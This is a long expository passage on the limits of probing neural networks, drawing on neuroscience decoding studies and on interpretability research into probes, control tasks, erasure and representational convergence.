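Deeper in the brain, it is harder to guess what a cell responds to, because its activity depends less directly on the senses. In *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (2005), Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues recorded brain cells in rats searching for food in an open enclosure. Some cells fired whenever the rat reached one of many regularly spaced places, which formed a grid of triangles across the floor. Neighbouring cells had grids with the same spacing but shifted positions. The pattern persisted in darkness,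 so it did not depend on the rat seeing its surroundings.

The researchers had the right variable, the rat's position, but its format was unfamiliar. Consider a simplified cell on a 2-metre track whose firing rises and falls as a cosine that repeats every 50 centimetres. A linear probe that must give the position as one number can explain at most

6 / (π² × 4²) ≈ 4%

of the variation in position, because the track contains four repeats. Adding more cells with the same spacing but shifted positions would not help. Cells with other spacings would, for the same reason that the modular addition network needed several frequencies. A larger enclosure also makes the pattern easier to recognise, because a small one contains only a few of the places where a cell fires.

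For faces, the obvious label was a person's identity. Some cells in the monkey brain respond to only a few of the faces that researchers show, so it seemed that they might represent particular individuals. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, generated faces from lists of 50 numbers that described their shape and appearance. They found that a cell's firing rate followed a weighted sum of these numbers,

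r = w · f + b

where f is the list for a face and w is the cell's own list of weights. This is the sum inside a linear probe, so changing a face in any direction at right angles to w leaves the cell's firing unchanged. Chang and Tsao used this fact to create faces that looked very different but produced the same response in a given cell. They could also reconstruct faces accurately from the activity of about 200 cells.

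The direction w has no everyday name. It may combine jaw width, skin tone and hairline height in proportions that nobody would think to label. Of the biological cases, this one comes closest to a missing concept. Chang and Tsao could still describe the code exactly, because they had measured faces in enough detail for a weighted sum to capture it.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, studied cells for which no single label is enough. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order, and either recognise the sequence later or reproduce it. Many cells responded to combinations of picture and task in ways that did not follow from their response to each. A simplified cell might have these firing rates, in spikes per second:

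| | Recognise | Reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 10 | 2 |
| Picture B | 2 | 10 |

The cell's average response is 6 for each picture and 6 for each task, so a researcher who tested the two variables separately would conclude that it tracks neither. Colour, ownership and turn are related in the same way in Othello, except that this cell has already multiplied its two variables. If Othello-GPT had contained a unit like this for each disc, the linear probes for black and white would have succeeded.

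Rigotti and colleagues could still decode a variable from the population after removing each cell's average preference for it. The mixtures also allowed a weighted sum of the cells' activity to read out more combinations of variables. When the monkeys made mistakes, the activity covered fewer independent dimensions, which links the mixtures to performance. However, the researchers did not edit the activity to test whether this drop caused the mistakes.

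Mixed responses also complicate attempts to avoid using labels. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) describes a relative of the sparse autoencoder that separated the activity of dopamine neurons into one part related to a reward's value and another related to how noticeable the stimulus was. A person still had to decide what each part meant, and Ba asks whether such parts are the ones the brain uses.

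### Should neuroscientists look for human categories?

In *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019), the neuroscientist György Buzsáki criticizes researchers for taking words such as "attention", "memory" and "imagination" from philosophy and psychology and then searching the brain for their counterparts. People chose these words long before they knew anything about neural circuits, so the brain may not be divided along the same lines. Buzsáki would start from the patterns the brain produces on its own and ask how they come to guide action.

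Brick, Hood and colleagues (2021), in *Illusory Essences*, make a similar criticism of psychology. People tend to assume that a named category has a single underlying cause. Two people diagnosed with autism can have very different symptoms, so comparing everyone who has the diagnosis with everyone who doesn't can hide differences that matter. In one study that Brick and colleagues describe, researchers took children who had difficulty with planning and self-control and grouped them by symptoms instead of diagnosis. They found three groups, and differences in brain connectivity best predicted how the groups differed in cognition.

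This objection applies more strongly to some labels than to others. Hafting and colleagues found grid cells by comparing brain activity with the rat's position, which they measured from outside, and measuring echo delay worked equally well in bats. Physical quantities like these have definite values whatever people call them. But "attention" may cover several processes, and "deception" in a language model could too, so a probe for such a word might detect one process and miss the rest.

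In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that being able to decode information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. The researchers' probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, and it can combine signals from a whole region. The rest of the brain may be unable to extract the same information, or may not use it. One remedy they discuss is to relate the decoder to behaviour, for example by testing whether decisions are faster when activity is farther from the classifier's boundary. Such a link would be better evidence that the brain uses the information than decoding accuracy alone, but it would still be a correlation.

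Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience's methods on a computer chip, a system whose workings people already understand, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record all of its 3,510 transistors and disable any of them.

When the researchers disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, the loss of some transistors prevented only one of the games from starting. Each transistor is a simple switch that contributes to general operations such as adding numbers, so it would be misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors also followed the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, although the chip has no part dedicated to brightness. A method that searched for common patterns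 without labels recovered some real components, including the chip's clock signal. None of the analyses produced the description an engineer would give, in which the chip moves numbers between storage units and performs arithmetic on them.

People designed the chip, so they already had the concepts needed to describe it. Jonas and Kording used games and brightness as labels, but the useful variables were the contents of the chip's storage units. An ordinary probe would probably have worked with labels for those contents. The study also shows that causal interventions do not correct a bad choice of label. Disabling certain transistors stops Donkey Kong from running, but "needed for Donkey Kong" is a poor description of what those transistors do.

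### Lessons for probes

Ivanova and colleagues draw on the brain studies to suggest changes in how researchers probe artificial networks. They point out that neuroscientists often reverse the probe, using an encoder to predict the activations from the labels. This measures how much of the activity the labels account for.

The simplified Othello layer stores only ownership and turn. An encoder with colour as its only label explains none of the variation in the layer's activations. With ownership it explains half, and with ownership and turn it explains all of it. Researchers who had labelled only colour would have seen from the unexplained variation that the layer contained something else, even if they had not yet thought of "mine" and "yours".

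An encoder cannot identify the missing variable, and in a large network any short list of labels would leave most of the activity unexplained. Lists are also hard to compare, because longer ones tend to fit better. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly predict a network's activations better than grammatical labels do, but would explain little about how the network works.

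A linear probe can underestimate what a brain or language model can use. Neuroscientists often justify linear probes by arguing that a weighted sum imitates what the next group of neurons can read, but many neurons combine their inputs nonlinearly, as do most steps between a language model's layers. A nonlinear probe can detect more, but it risks computing the feature itself instead of finding one the system has already computed. Neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina", because a powerful enough probe could identify objects from activity in the eye.

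### How far does the comparison reach?

In most of these cases, researchers found a code after choosing variables or measurements that suited the animal, and they could describe it in human terms. "A small dark object moving against its background" is an unusual label for a fibre in the frog's optic nerve, but anyone can understand it. The frog's fibre is evidence of label mismatch, while grid cells and spike timing are evidence of format mismatch. None of the cases shows that an animal uses a concept people could never grasp.

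A list of successful discoveries can't include a neural code that people cannot describe. If such codes exist, they belong to cells that researchers recorded but could not explain. The biological record therefore shows that wrong labels are common and that people can often correct them, but it can't show how many they are unable to correct.

Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains. Lettvin and colleagues sampled fibres from an optic nerve that contains about half a million, whereas researchers can record every activation in a network, repeat an input exactly and run many copies. They can also edit a single direction and leave everything else unchanged. Ivanova and colleagues note that interventions in brains are usually less precise. A wrong label should therefore be easier to detect in a network, although the microprocessor study shows that complete access is not enough.

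Biologists have an advantage in choosing labels because they know what animals must do to survive. A frog, for example, must catch insects, and a bat must avoid walls. The same reasoning suggests labeling the discs in Othello-GPT by whether they belong to the player about to move. This reasoning works less well for a language model because predicting text can require almost any kind of knowledge, which leaves too many possible labels.

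Language models learn from human writing, which already sorts the world into human categories. Frogs, bats and AlphaZero did not learn that way. The animal cases may therefore be a better guide to networks trained on games, proteins or raw sensor readings than to networks trained on text, where there is more reason to expect at least some human categories.

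## Why would a network's categories differ from ours, and why might they agree?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the errors in its output, so two networks that give the same answers do equally well even if they sort their inputs differently. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) therefore questions the common inference that a network must have learned human concepts if it can do a human task. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes might use cues that people also use, such as shape or laces, but it might instead use a sweater texture that people ignore, or an accident of the dataset, such as the background.

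Freiesleben concludes that networks learn more than accidental patterns, because parts of trained networks often work well on new tasks. He thinks concept activation vectors show that networks also learn some human concepts. He speculates that the useful concepts people do not use far outnumber the concepts they do. Nobody has counted either kind, and his main evidence is Ilyas and colleagues' work on adversarial examples.

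A network may also behave as if it had a category that it does not store anywhere. Suppose a navigation program compares the travel times of all possible routes and picks the fastest. At rush hour it will avoid the town centre, but it stores only a travel time for each street, so even a complete list of its variables would not include a rule to avoid the centre. If a network pursued a goal in the same way, researchers could label all its features correctly and still not find the goal among them.

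### An easy feature and a hard one

When a network does store two features and uses both, one can be much more conspicuous than the other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature is the value of one entry. The hard feature is 1 if four other entries contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. It is hard to learn because changing any one of the four reverses the answer, so no single entry helps predict it. The other 27 entries affect neither feature.

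The networks learned both features perfectly, including on lists they had not seen. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard feature.

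The difference would matter less to a probe than one might expect from these percentages. A yes-or-no feature splits the inputs into two groups, and the variation it explains grows with the square of the distance between the groups' average activations. A tenfold difference in variation therefore means that the averages are only about 3.2 times as far apart for one feature as for the other. The network's output stage also reads both features from this layer with weighted sums and makes no errors, so a linear probe trained with the right labels could do the same, even for the hard feature, whose signal is weak.

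### Why the hard feature takes up less room

One cause is the order in which networks learn features. They learn the easy feature almost immediately, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variation. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was improving on the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

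The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. Take a simpler version with two inputs, where the feature is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute "at least one" and "both" and subtract the second from the first. Or it could compute "only X" and "only Y" and add them:

| X | Y | At least one | Both | Only X | Only Y | Feature |
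|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first method doesn't preserve which input was 1 when only one was, and the second doesn't distinguish two zeros from two ones. Neither pair of columns can therefore be converted into the other, so two networks that compute the same feature may have quite different activations. A network can also mix such methods, which spreads the feature's computation over more directions.

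To allow for this, the researchers gave every combination of the relevant inputs its own label and measured how much variation the labels explained together. This alone did not close the gap, but the gap vanished when they also trained the hard feature first. In some cases, the hard feature then explained slightly more variation than the easy one.

Similar biases appeared in transformers and image networks. Features accounted for more variation when they were common in the training data or when a transformer had to report them earlier in its output. Some combinations of network, training method and task changed or reversed the pattern, so the easy feature does not always account for the most variation.

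Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the features that are easiest to detect. Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks. Causal interventions only partly solve the problem, because researchers usually choose what to edit from the features they have already found.

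### Computing on encrypted numbers

As an extreme case, Lampinen and colleagues point to homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them first. For a toy version, encrypt 3 and 4 by adding the secret keys 8 and 9 and keeping only the last digit:

3 + 8 = 11, which becomes 1

4 + 9 = 13, which becomes 3

Adding the encrypted numbers gives 1 + 3 = 4. Subtracting both keys gives 4 − 8 − 9 = −13, and adding 20 to return to the digits 0 to 9 gives 7, which is 3 + 4. Someone who saw only the encrypted addition would see 1, 3 and 4 and have no reason to think of 3, 4 and 7.

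This toy code is easy to break. If the keys never change, 3 always becomes 1, and a probe with one output per digit could learn the code from enough labelled examples. Real schemes are designed to resist this, and they allow multiplication as well as addition. *Crypto-Nets* (2014) explains that any computation can be written as additions and multiplications of bits, and in 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry showed that a scheme can allow an unlimited number of both. So a system can in principle carry out any computation while keeping its variables in a form designed to be unreadable.

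One reply is that computing with encrypted variables takes a lot of work. In the schemes that *Crypto-Nets* considers, both the amount of work and the length of the encrypted numbers grow with the number of operations. *An End-to-End Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Network* (2025) still describes privacy-preserving networks as tending to be slow and inefficient. Ordinary training does not reward secrecy, so a network that hid its variables this way would do the extra work without any benefit. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that constraints of this kind may push brains and networks towards simpler formats.

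### Reading with the network's own layers

A second reply is that a network that uses a variable must contain the means to read it. Let h be the activation at some layer and g the calculation that the later layers perform, so that the output is g(h). If the output reveals the variable, g is a decoder for it, so a probe for that variable never needs to be more complex than g. In the experiment with easy and hard features, g was a single weighted sum for each feature, so a linear probe was enough. An encrypted network whose output people can read must have its key somewhere in its weights or activations. The onion code that Csordás and colleagues found also fits, since a probe could read it by removing one symbol at a time, as the network did.

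The argument shows that a decoder exists, but not that researchers can find it. From an early layer of a large language model, g may consist of dozens of nonlinear layers, which is too complex for a linear probe to imitate. Researchers would also need to know which variable to look for and have enough labelled examples to train such a complex decoder.

The later layers may also need only a combination of variables. To decrypt the toy sum, a network needs only the sum of the keys, 17, because 4 − 17 = −13, which again gives 7. It could not recover the 3 or the 4 from that total alone, even though changing either number changes the answer. The argument guarantees a decoder for the variable the later layers extract, which may not be the one the researcher has labelled.

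### When does a concept become a straight line?

If a network stores a concept along a direction, a linear probe can read it without imitating any later layers. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) work out when training produces such directions. They consider squares and circles that are either red or blue, and ask whether the step from the average circle to the average square is the same for both colours.

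Call the part of the step that does not depend on colour S and the part that reverses with colour I. The step is then S + I for red objects and S − I for blue ones. If S and I are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the two steps is

α = (‖S‖² − ‖I‖²) / (‖S‖² + ‖I‖²) = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

where ν = ‖I‖² / ‖S‖². If α is 1, the steps are parallel and shape has a single direction. If α is 0, the steps are at right angles.

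For a simple linear network trained until it stops changing, Yang and colleagues proved that

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ is the ratio in the raw inputs and ν_y is the ratio in the outputs that the network learns to produce. With νₓ = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.16, the square root is 0.2 and α is 0.67. If either ratio is zero, α is 1. The second ratio is zero when the training labels give shape and colour separately. This suggests that linear codes are most likely for concepts that the training data or labels already separate from others, which is less reassuring about concepts that nobody labelled.

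The value of α also affects whether a probe works outside the examples it was trained on. If a researcher trains a shape probe on red objects and tests it on blue ones, its error rate is roughly

Φ(−αd / 2σ)

where d is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ is the spread of the blue objects along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is 4σ, the error is about 2% when α is 1, 9% when α is 0.67 and 50% when α is 0. So a probe can be accurate on red objects and useless on blue ones even though the network represents shape in both.

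The exact formula assumes a linear network and a symmetrical dataset with two concepts. In a deep image network trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, α levelled off well below 1. Yang and colleagues also proved that common nonlinear functions weaken the alignment. They found that removing nonlinearities from the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4 helped linear probes generalise.

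### Does the world favour certain categories?

A readable format helps little if the network's categories are unfamiliar. The natural abstraction hypothesis, John Wentworth's research programme, gives a reason to expect familiar ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on AI safety, describes the hypothesis as the claim that basic features of the world lead almost any system that learns about it to the same categories. For example, anyone who wants to predict when a pan of water will boil needs to know its temperature but not the positions of individual molecules.

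The essay predicts that agreement will depend on the kind of concept. There may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people use, so a more advanced system might keep using them. But people have repeatedly replaced their theoretical concepts in physics and mathematics with more useful ones, and an advanced system might continue the process. Other concepts are useful only for a particular purpose, as "pawn" is for chess, and a system may invent its own for tasks people have not thought much about. AlphaZero's unnamed plans are an example. The invisible patterns that image classifiers use suggest that agreement may be less likely than the essay predicts even for "dog", at least in the networks that Ilyas and colleagues tested.

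In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a related claim that is easier to test. They propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, because the hypothesis treats pictures and text as shadows of the same world.

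"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the other pictures with the most similar activations in the vision model. It then found the captions with the most similar activations to that picture's caption in the language model, and counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Language models that predicted text better tended to agree more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were also more similar to one another.

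Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Training on more tasks leaves fewer internal codes that work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which further reduces the number of possible codes.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur close together. For observations a and b, the product of their activations then approaches, up to a constant,

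log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur within a short period. If two events each occur in 10% of periods and occur together in 2%, the value is log(0.02 / 0.01), or about 0.69. A camera and a written diary that both recorded every event, each in its own way, would give the same probabilities, so networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. Colours provide a real example. Similarities calculated from how colours occur together in photographs and from how colour words occur together in text are both close to the way people perceive colours.

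Real pictures and texts of the same event do not record all the same information. Huh and colleagues ask how language could fully convey a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions did increase the agreement between language and vision models, as expected from their argument. Huh and colleagues also say that systems built for one narrow task, such as predicting protein structure, may be an exception to this agreement, because a shortcut may serve such a system better than a model of the world.

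### How much do networks agree?

In Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language, the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that is high or low. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using 1,024 pairs and the ten nearest neighbours of each. Two unrelated networks would share 10/1,023 of their neighbours by chance, or about 0.1 out of ten. A score of 0.16 means that the networks share 1.6 out of ten on average, which is far above chance but still leaves most neighbours different.

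Gröger and colleagues found a more serious problem with another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Its score rises with the number of dimensions in the networks' activations, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Both effects can make larger networks seem to converge when they do not.

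To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and recalculated the score many times. If τ is a score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.30 with τ = 0.25 thus falls to 0.07. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which inputs were neighbours, but not about how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local and global agreement is still hard to interpret.

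*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their activations were similar while they processed the input, but not during the steps that turn it into an answer. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Models with random weights had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The exact gap may depend on flaws in CKA, but the high score for untrained models shows that similarity can come from a shared design. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) found that the agreement between vision and language models also depends on which images researchers select.

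The experiments with easy and hard features suggest another reason for caution. Lampinen and colleagues point out that networks may be converging mainly on the easiest features, which dominate their activations whether or not they matter most to the task. Correcting for chance would not remove this effect, because the networks really do share the easy features. Two networks could agree on most neighbours and still differ in the small part of the variation that carries a hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues also consider the more optimistic explanation that networks reach similar solutions because of limits on what they can compute and learn efficiently.

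### Agreement with people

Networks could agree perfectly with one another without sharing human categories. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied carry over from one network to another, but people can't see them and have no names for them. If networks converge on these patterns, probes with human labels will miss the same features in every model.

One philosophical objection is that similarity scores cannot determine what an activation is about, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) links to the disjunction problem. For example, the activity of a frog's convexity detectors does not by itself settle whether they represent "fly" or "small dark moving object", even if it perfectly matches the activity in another frog. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in its tasks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained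 on different kinds of data share structure, but objects that reality is not a representation, so it is unclear what it would mean for representations to converge on it.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers a more direct reason to expect human categories in language models, which learn from human writing: learning a language may mean learning the categories its words express. To predict what comes next in a story about a broken promise, for example, a model needs to distinguish promises from predictions. People also tend to build systems that imitate human reasoning and performance. Huh and colleagues think this could make networks more human-like, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

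A model can make a distinction in its output without storing it as a separate variable, and text contains regularities that its writers never noticed. A variable the model uses may also be a human concept that the researcher did not expect. For example, Llama-3.1-8B computes an ordinary sum when it answers a question about months.

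## What does a probe's success or silence prove?

A high probe score shows that a property can be decoded from the network's activations, not that the network uses it. A low score shows only that this kind of probe, trained with these labels and this much data, did not find the property.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) argues that little follows from a high probe score. But it assumes that a model cannot use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance. The simplified Othello layer, which stores only who owns a disc and whose turn it is, is a counterexample. A linear probe for colour does no better than chance there, but a later layer could multiply the two numbers to get the colour and use it.

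### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A more flexible probe misses less, but it may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. If an activation preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this danger.

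Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag in every sentence. "Run" might always have tag 40, whether it was a noun or a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang call predicting the random tags a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

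| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 intermediate values | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 intermediate values | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task, but it could memorise almost any labelling. On a second task, finding the word each word depends on grammatically, it scored higher with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

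Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes for parts of speech were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, so a probe there can do well by memorising each word's usual part of speech.

This also means that a control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to treating the score as a measure of the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe got 74.5% of random tags right and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. If the probe alone were responsible for learning the random tags, it should learn them equally well from any activations.

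*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, explains that when a probe has low selectivity, researchers cannot tell what it has exploited. Low selectivity therefore does not show that the property is absent. Always choosing the most selective probe would also favour linear probes, which miss unfamiliar shapes. That rule might have excluded the nonlinear probe that first found the board state in Othello-GPT.

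Control labels can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves that shortcut but removes any other relationship between activations and labels.

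They compared the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed one. Each of the 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than its control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

### Information for a particular reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the choice of probe into the definition of information. Standard information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader could break a typical encryption scheme, so an encrypted message would count as no less informative than the original. Xu and colleagues instead measure what a reader limited to some family of models V, such as linear probes, can learn about a property Y from an activation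 X:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) over all models f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The penalty is 0 bits if that probability is 100% and 1 bit if it is 50%.

In the simplified Othello layer, with all four cases equally likely, a probe that can't see the activation can only give each colour a 50% probability, for a penalty of 1 bit. The best linear probe sees the activation but still gives each colour 50%, so the usable information for it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A probe that can multiply is always right and has no penalty, so the usable information for it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

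If the next layer multiplied ownership by turn and stored the result, a linear probe could then read colour, although no new information had arrived. Computation can create usable information in this sense, which is why Alain and Bengio's probes could improve from layer to layer.

A linear and a nonlinear probe can give different scores for the same layer without either being wrong. What the network can use depends on what the rest of the network can extract from that layer. More flexible families of probes also need more data. The error bound that Xu and colleagues prove for their estimates grows with the flexibility of the probe family and shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. A flexible probe trained on few examples may miss a property that it could learn to detect with more.

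### What happens when researchers erase a property?

If a network uses a property, removing the property should harm its performance. Elazar and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the probe's direction w from every activation h:

h′ = h − (w · h) w / ‖w‖²

Since w · h′ = 0, the probe can no longer tell the activations apart. Another probe might still find the property along another direction, so they repeated the step until new probes did barely better than always guessing the most common class. With several classes, each round removes several directions. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. Without the edits, BERT got about 94% of words right.

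| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common class | Words right after erasure | Words right after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes could decode phrase boundaries, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure across the six properties studied, though six is too small a sample to rule out a relationship.

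The conclusion that BERT does not use phrase boundaries itself rests on a null result, from a test in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as it mostly is in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing information about where they end reduced it to 56.2%. Removing random directions reduced accuracy less. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the time they are erased.

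Erasure can also remove more than the intended concept. To erase labels for grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions, after which BERT predicted only 7.1% of words correctly. It predicted 12.3% correctly after they removed 738 random directions instead, so most of the damage could come from the number of directions. When they supplied the correct labels again and retrained the output stage, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that they had removed other information too. Accuracy recovered fully when they ran the same test on parts of speech.

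The procedure relies on linear probes, so it misses whatever they miss. In the simplified Othello layer, the first probe for colour would perform at chance, so the procedure would stop before removing anything.

### When a causal test fits anything

Erasure is a crude intervention. In a more precise one, researchers propose an algorithm that a network might follow, find the part of the activation that seems to store one of the algorithm's variables, and replace that part with its value on another input. If the output changes as it would under the algorithm, they conclude that the network follows it.

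To find that part, researchers learn a map that rewrites the activation as a list of variables and can be reversed after the swap. They usually restrict the map to linear operations, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it.

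Two of those conditions are that, at each layer, every input produces a different activation and every possible output has some activation that produces it. These conditions let the map do the algorithm's computation itself, much as an overly flexible probe does the network's. Roughly, the map can identify the inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supply an activation that produces that answer.

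Sutter and colleagues tested this with sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. A flexible map made the proposed algorithm fit perfectly even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in a fully trained model. But the flexible map failed when the test sentences used names missing from its training data, so testing on systematically different inputs can expose some false fits.

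Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. This is a problem for researchers looking for features in unfamiliar shapes, because a restricted map may miss such a feature, while an unrestricted map may seem to find a feature that isn't there. The evidence that Othello-GPT uses ownership is less vulnerable to false findings, because the edit adds only one fixed direction per square and so can compute little of the answer itself.

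### A floor and a ceiling for each score

A probe's score also depends on how predictable the property is from the data, whatever the network does. Garg's comparison of probes with simpler information, which explained the 75% accuracy on Othello-GPT, is part of a general method for taking this into account. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the gap between them is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

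U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect, as medical researchers do when they pool drug trials. Each result has a sampling variance σᵢ², which measures how noisy it is. The true effect also varies between studies, with variance τ², which the network must infer. The network should weight each study by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). Garg probed for the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor uses only the sampling variances, while the ceiling also uses the results.

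Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise dominated:

| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe's R² | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Noisier | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

For the original data, the share is (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78. The noisier results contained less information about τ², but the probe recovered about the same share of what was available. The raw score fell by more than a third and the network's prediction error rose at least twelvefold, but this doesn't show that the network had stopped representing the variable properly. A low score is evidence that something is missing only if the ceiling is high.

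A high probe score is less impressive when the floor, the score reachable from the text alone, is also high. Other researchers had reported that language models represent the coordinates of named places. Garg predicted coordinates around the world from short strings of letters in the names with an R² of 0.61, though the published probes still closed 63–77% of the gap between that and a perfect score. For places in New York City, the floor was 0.33, and the published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36. In another study, probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier given only the text of the conversations reached 92–98%.

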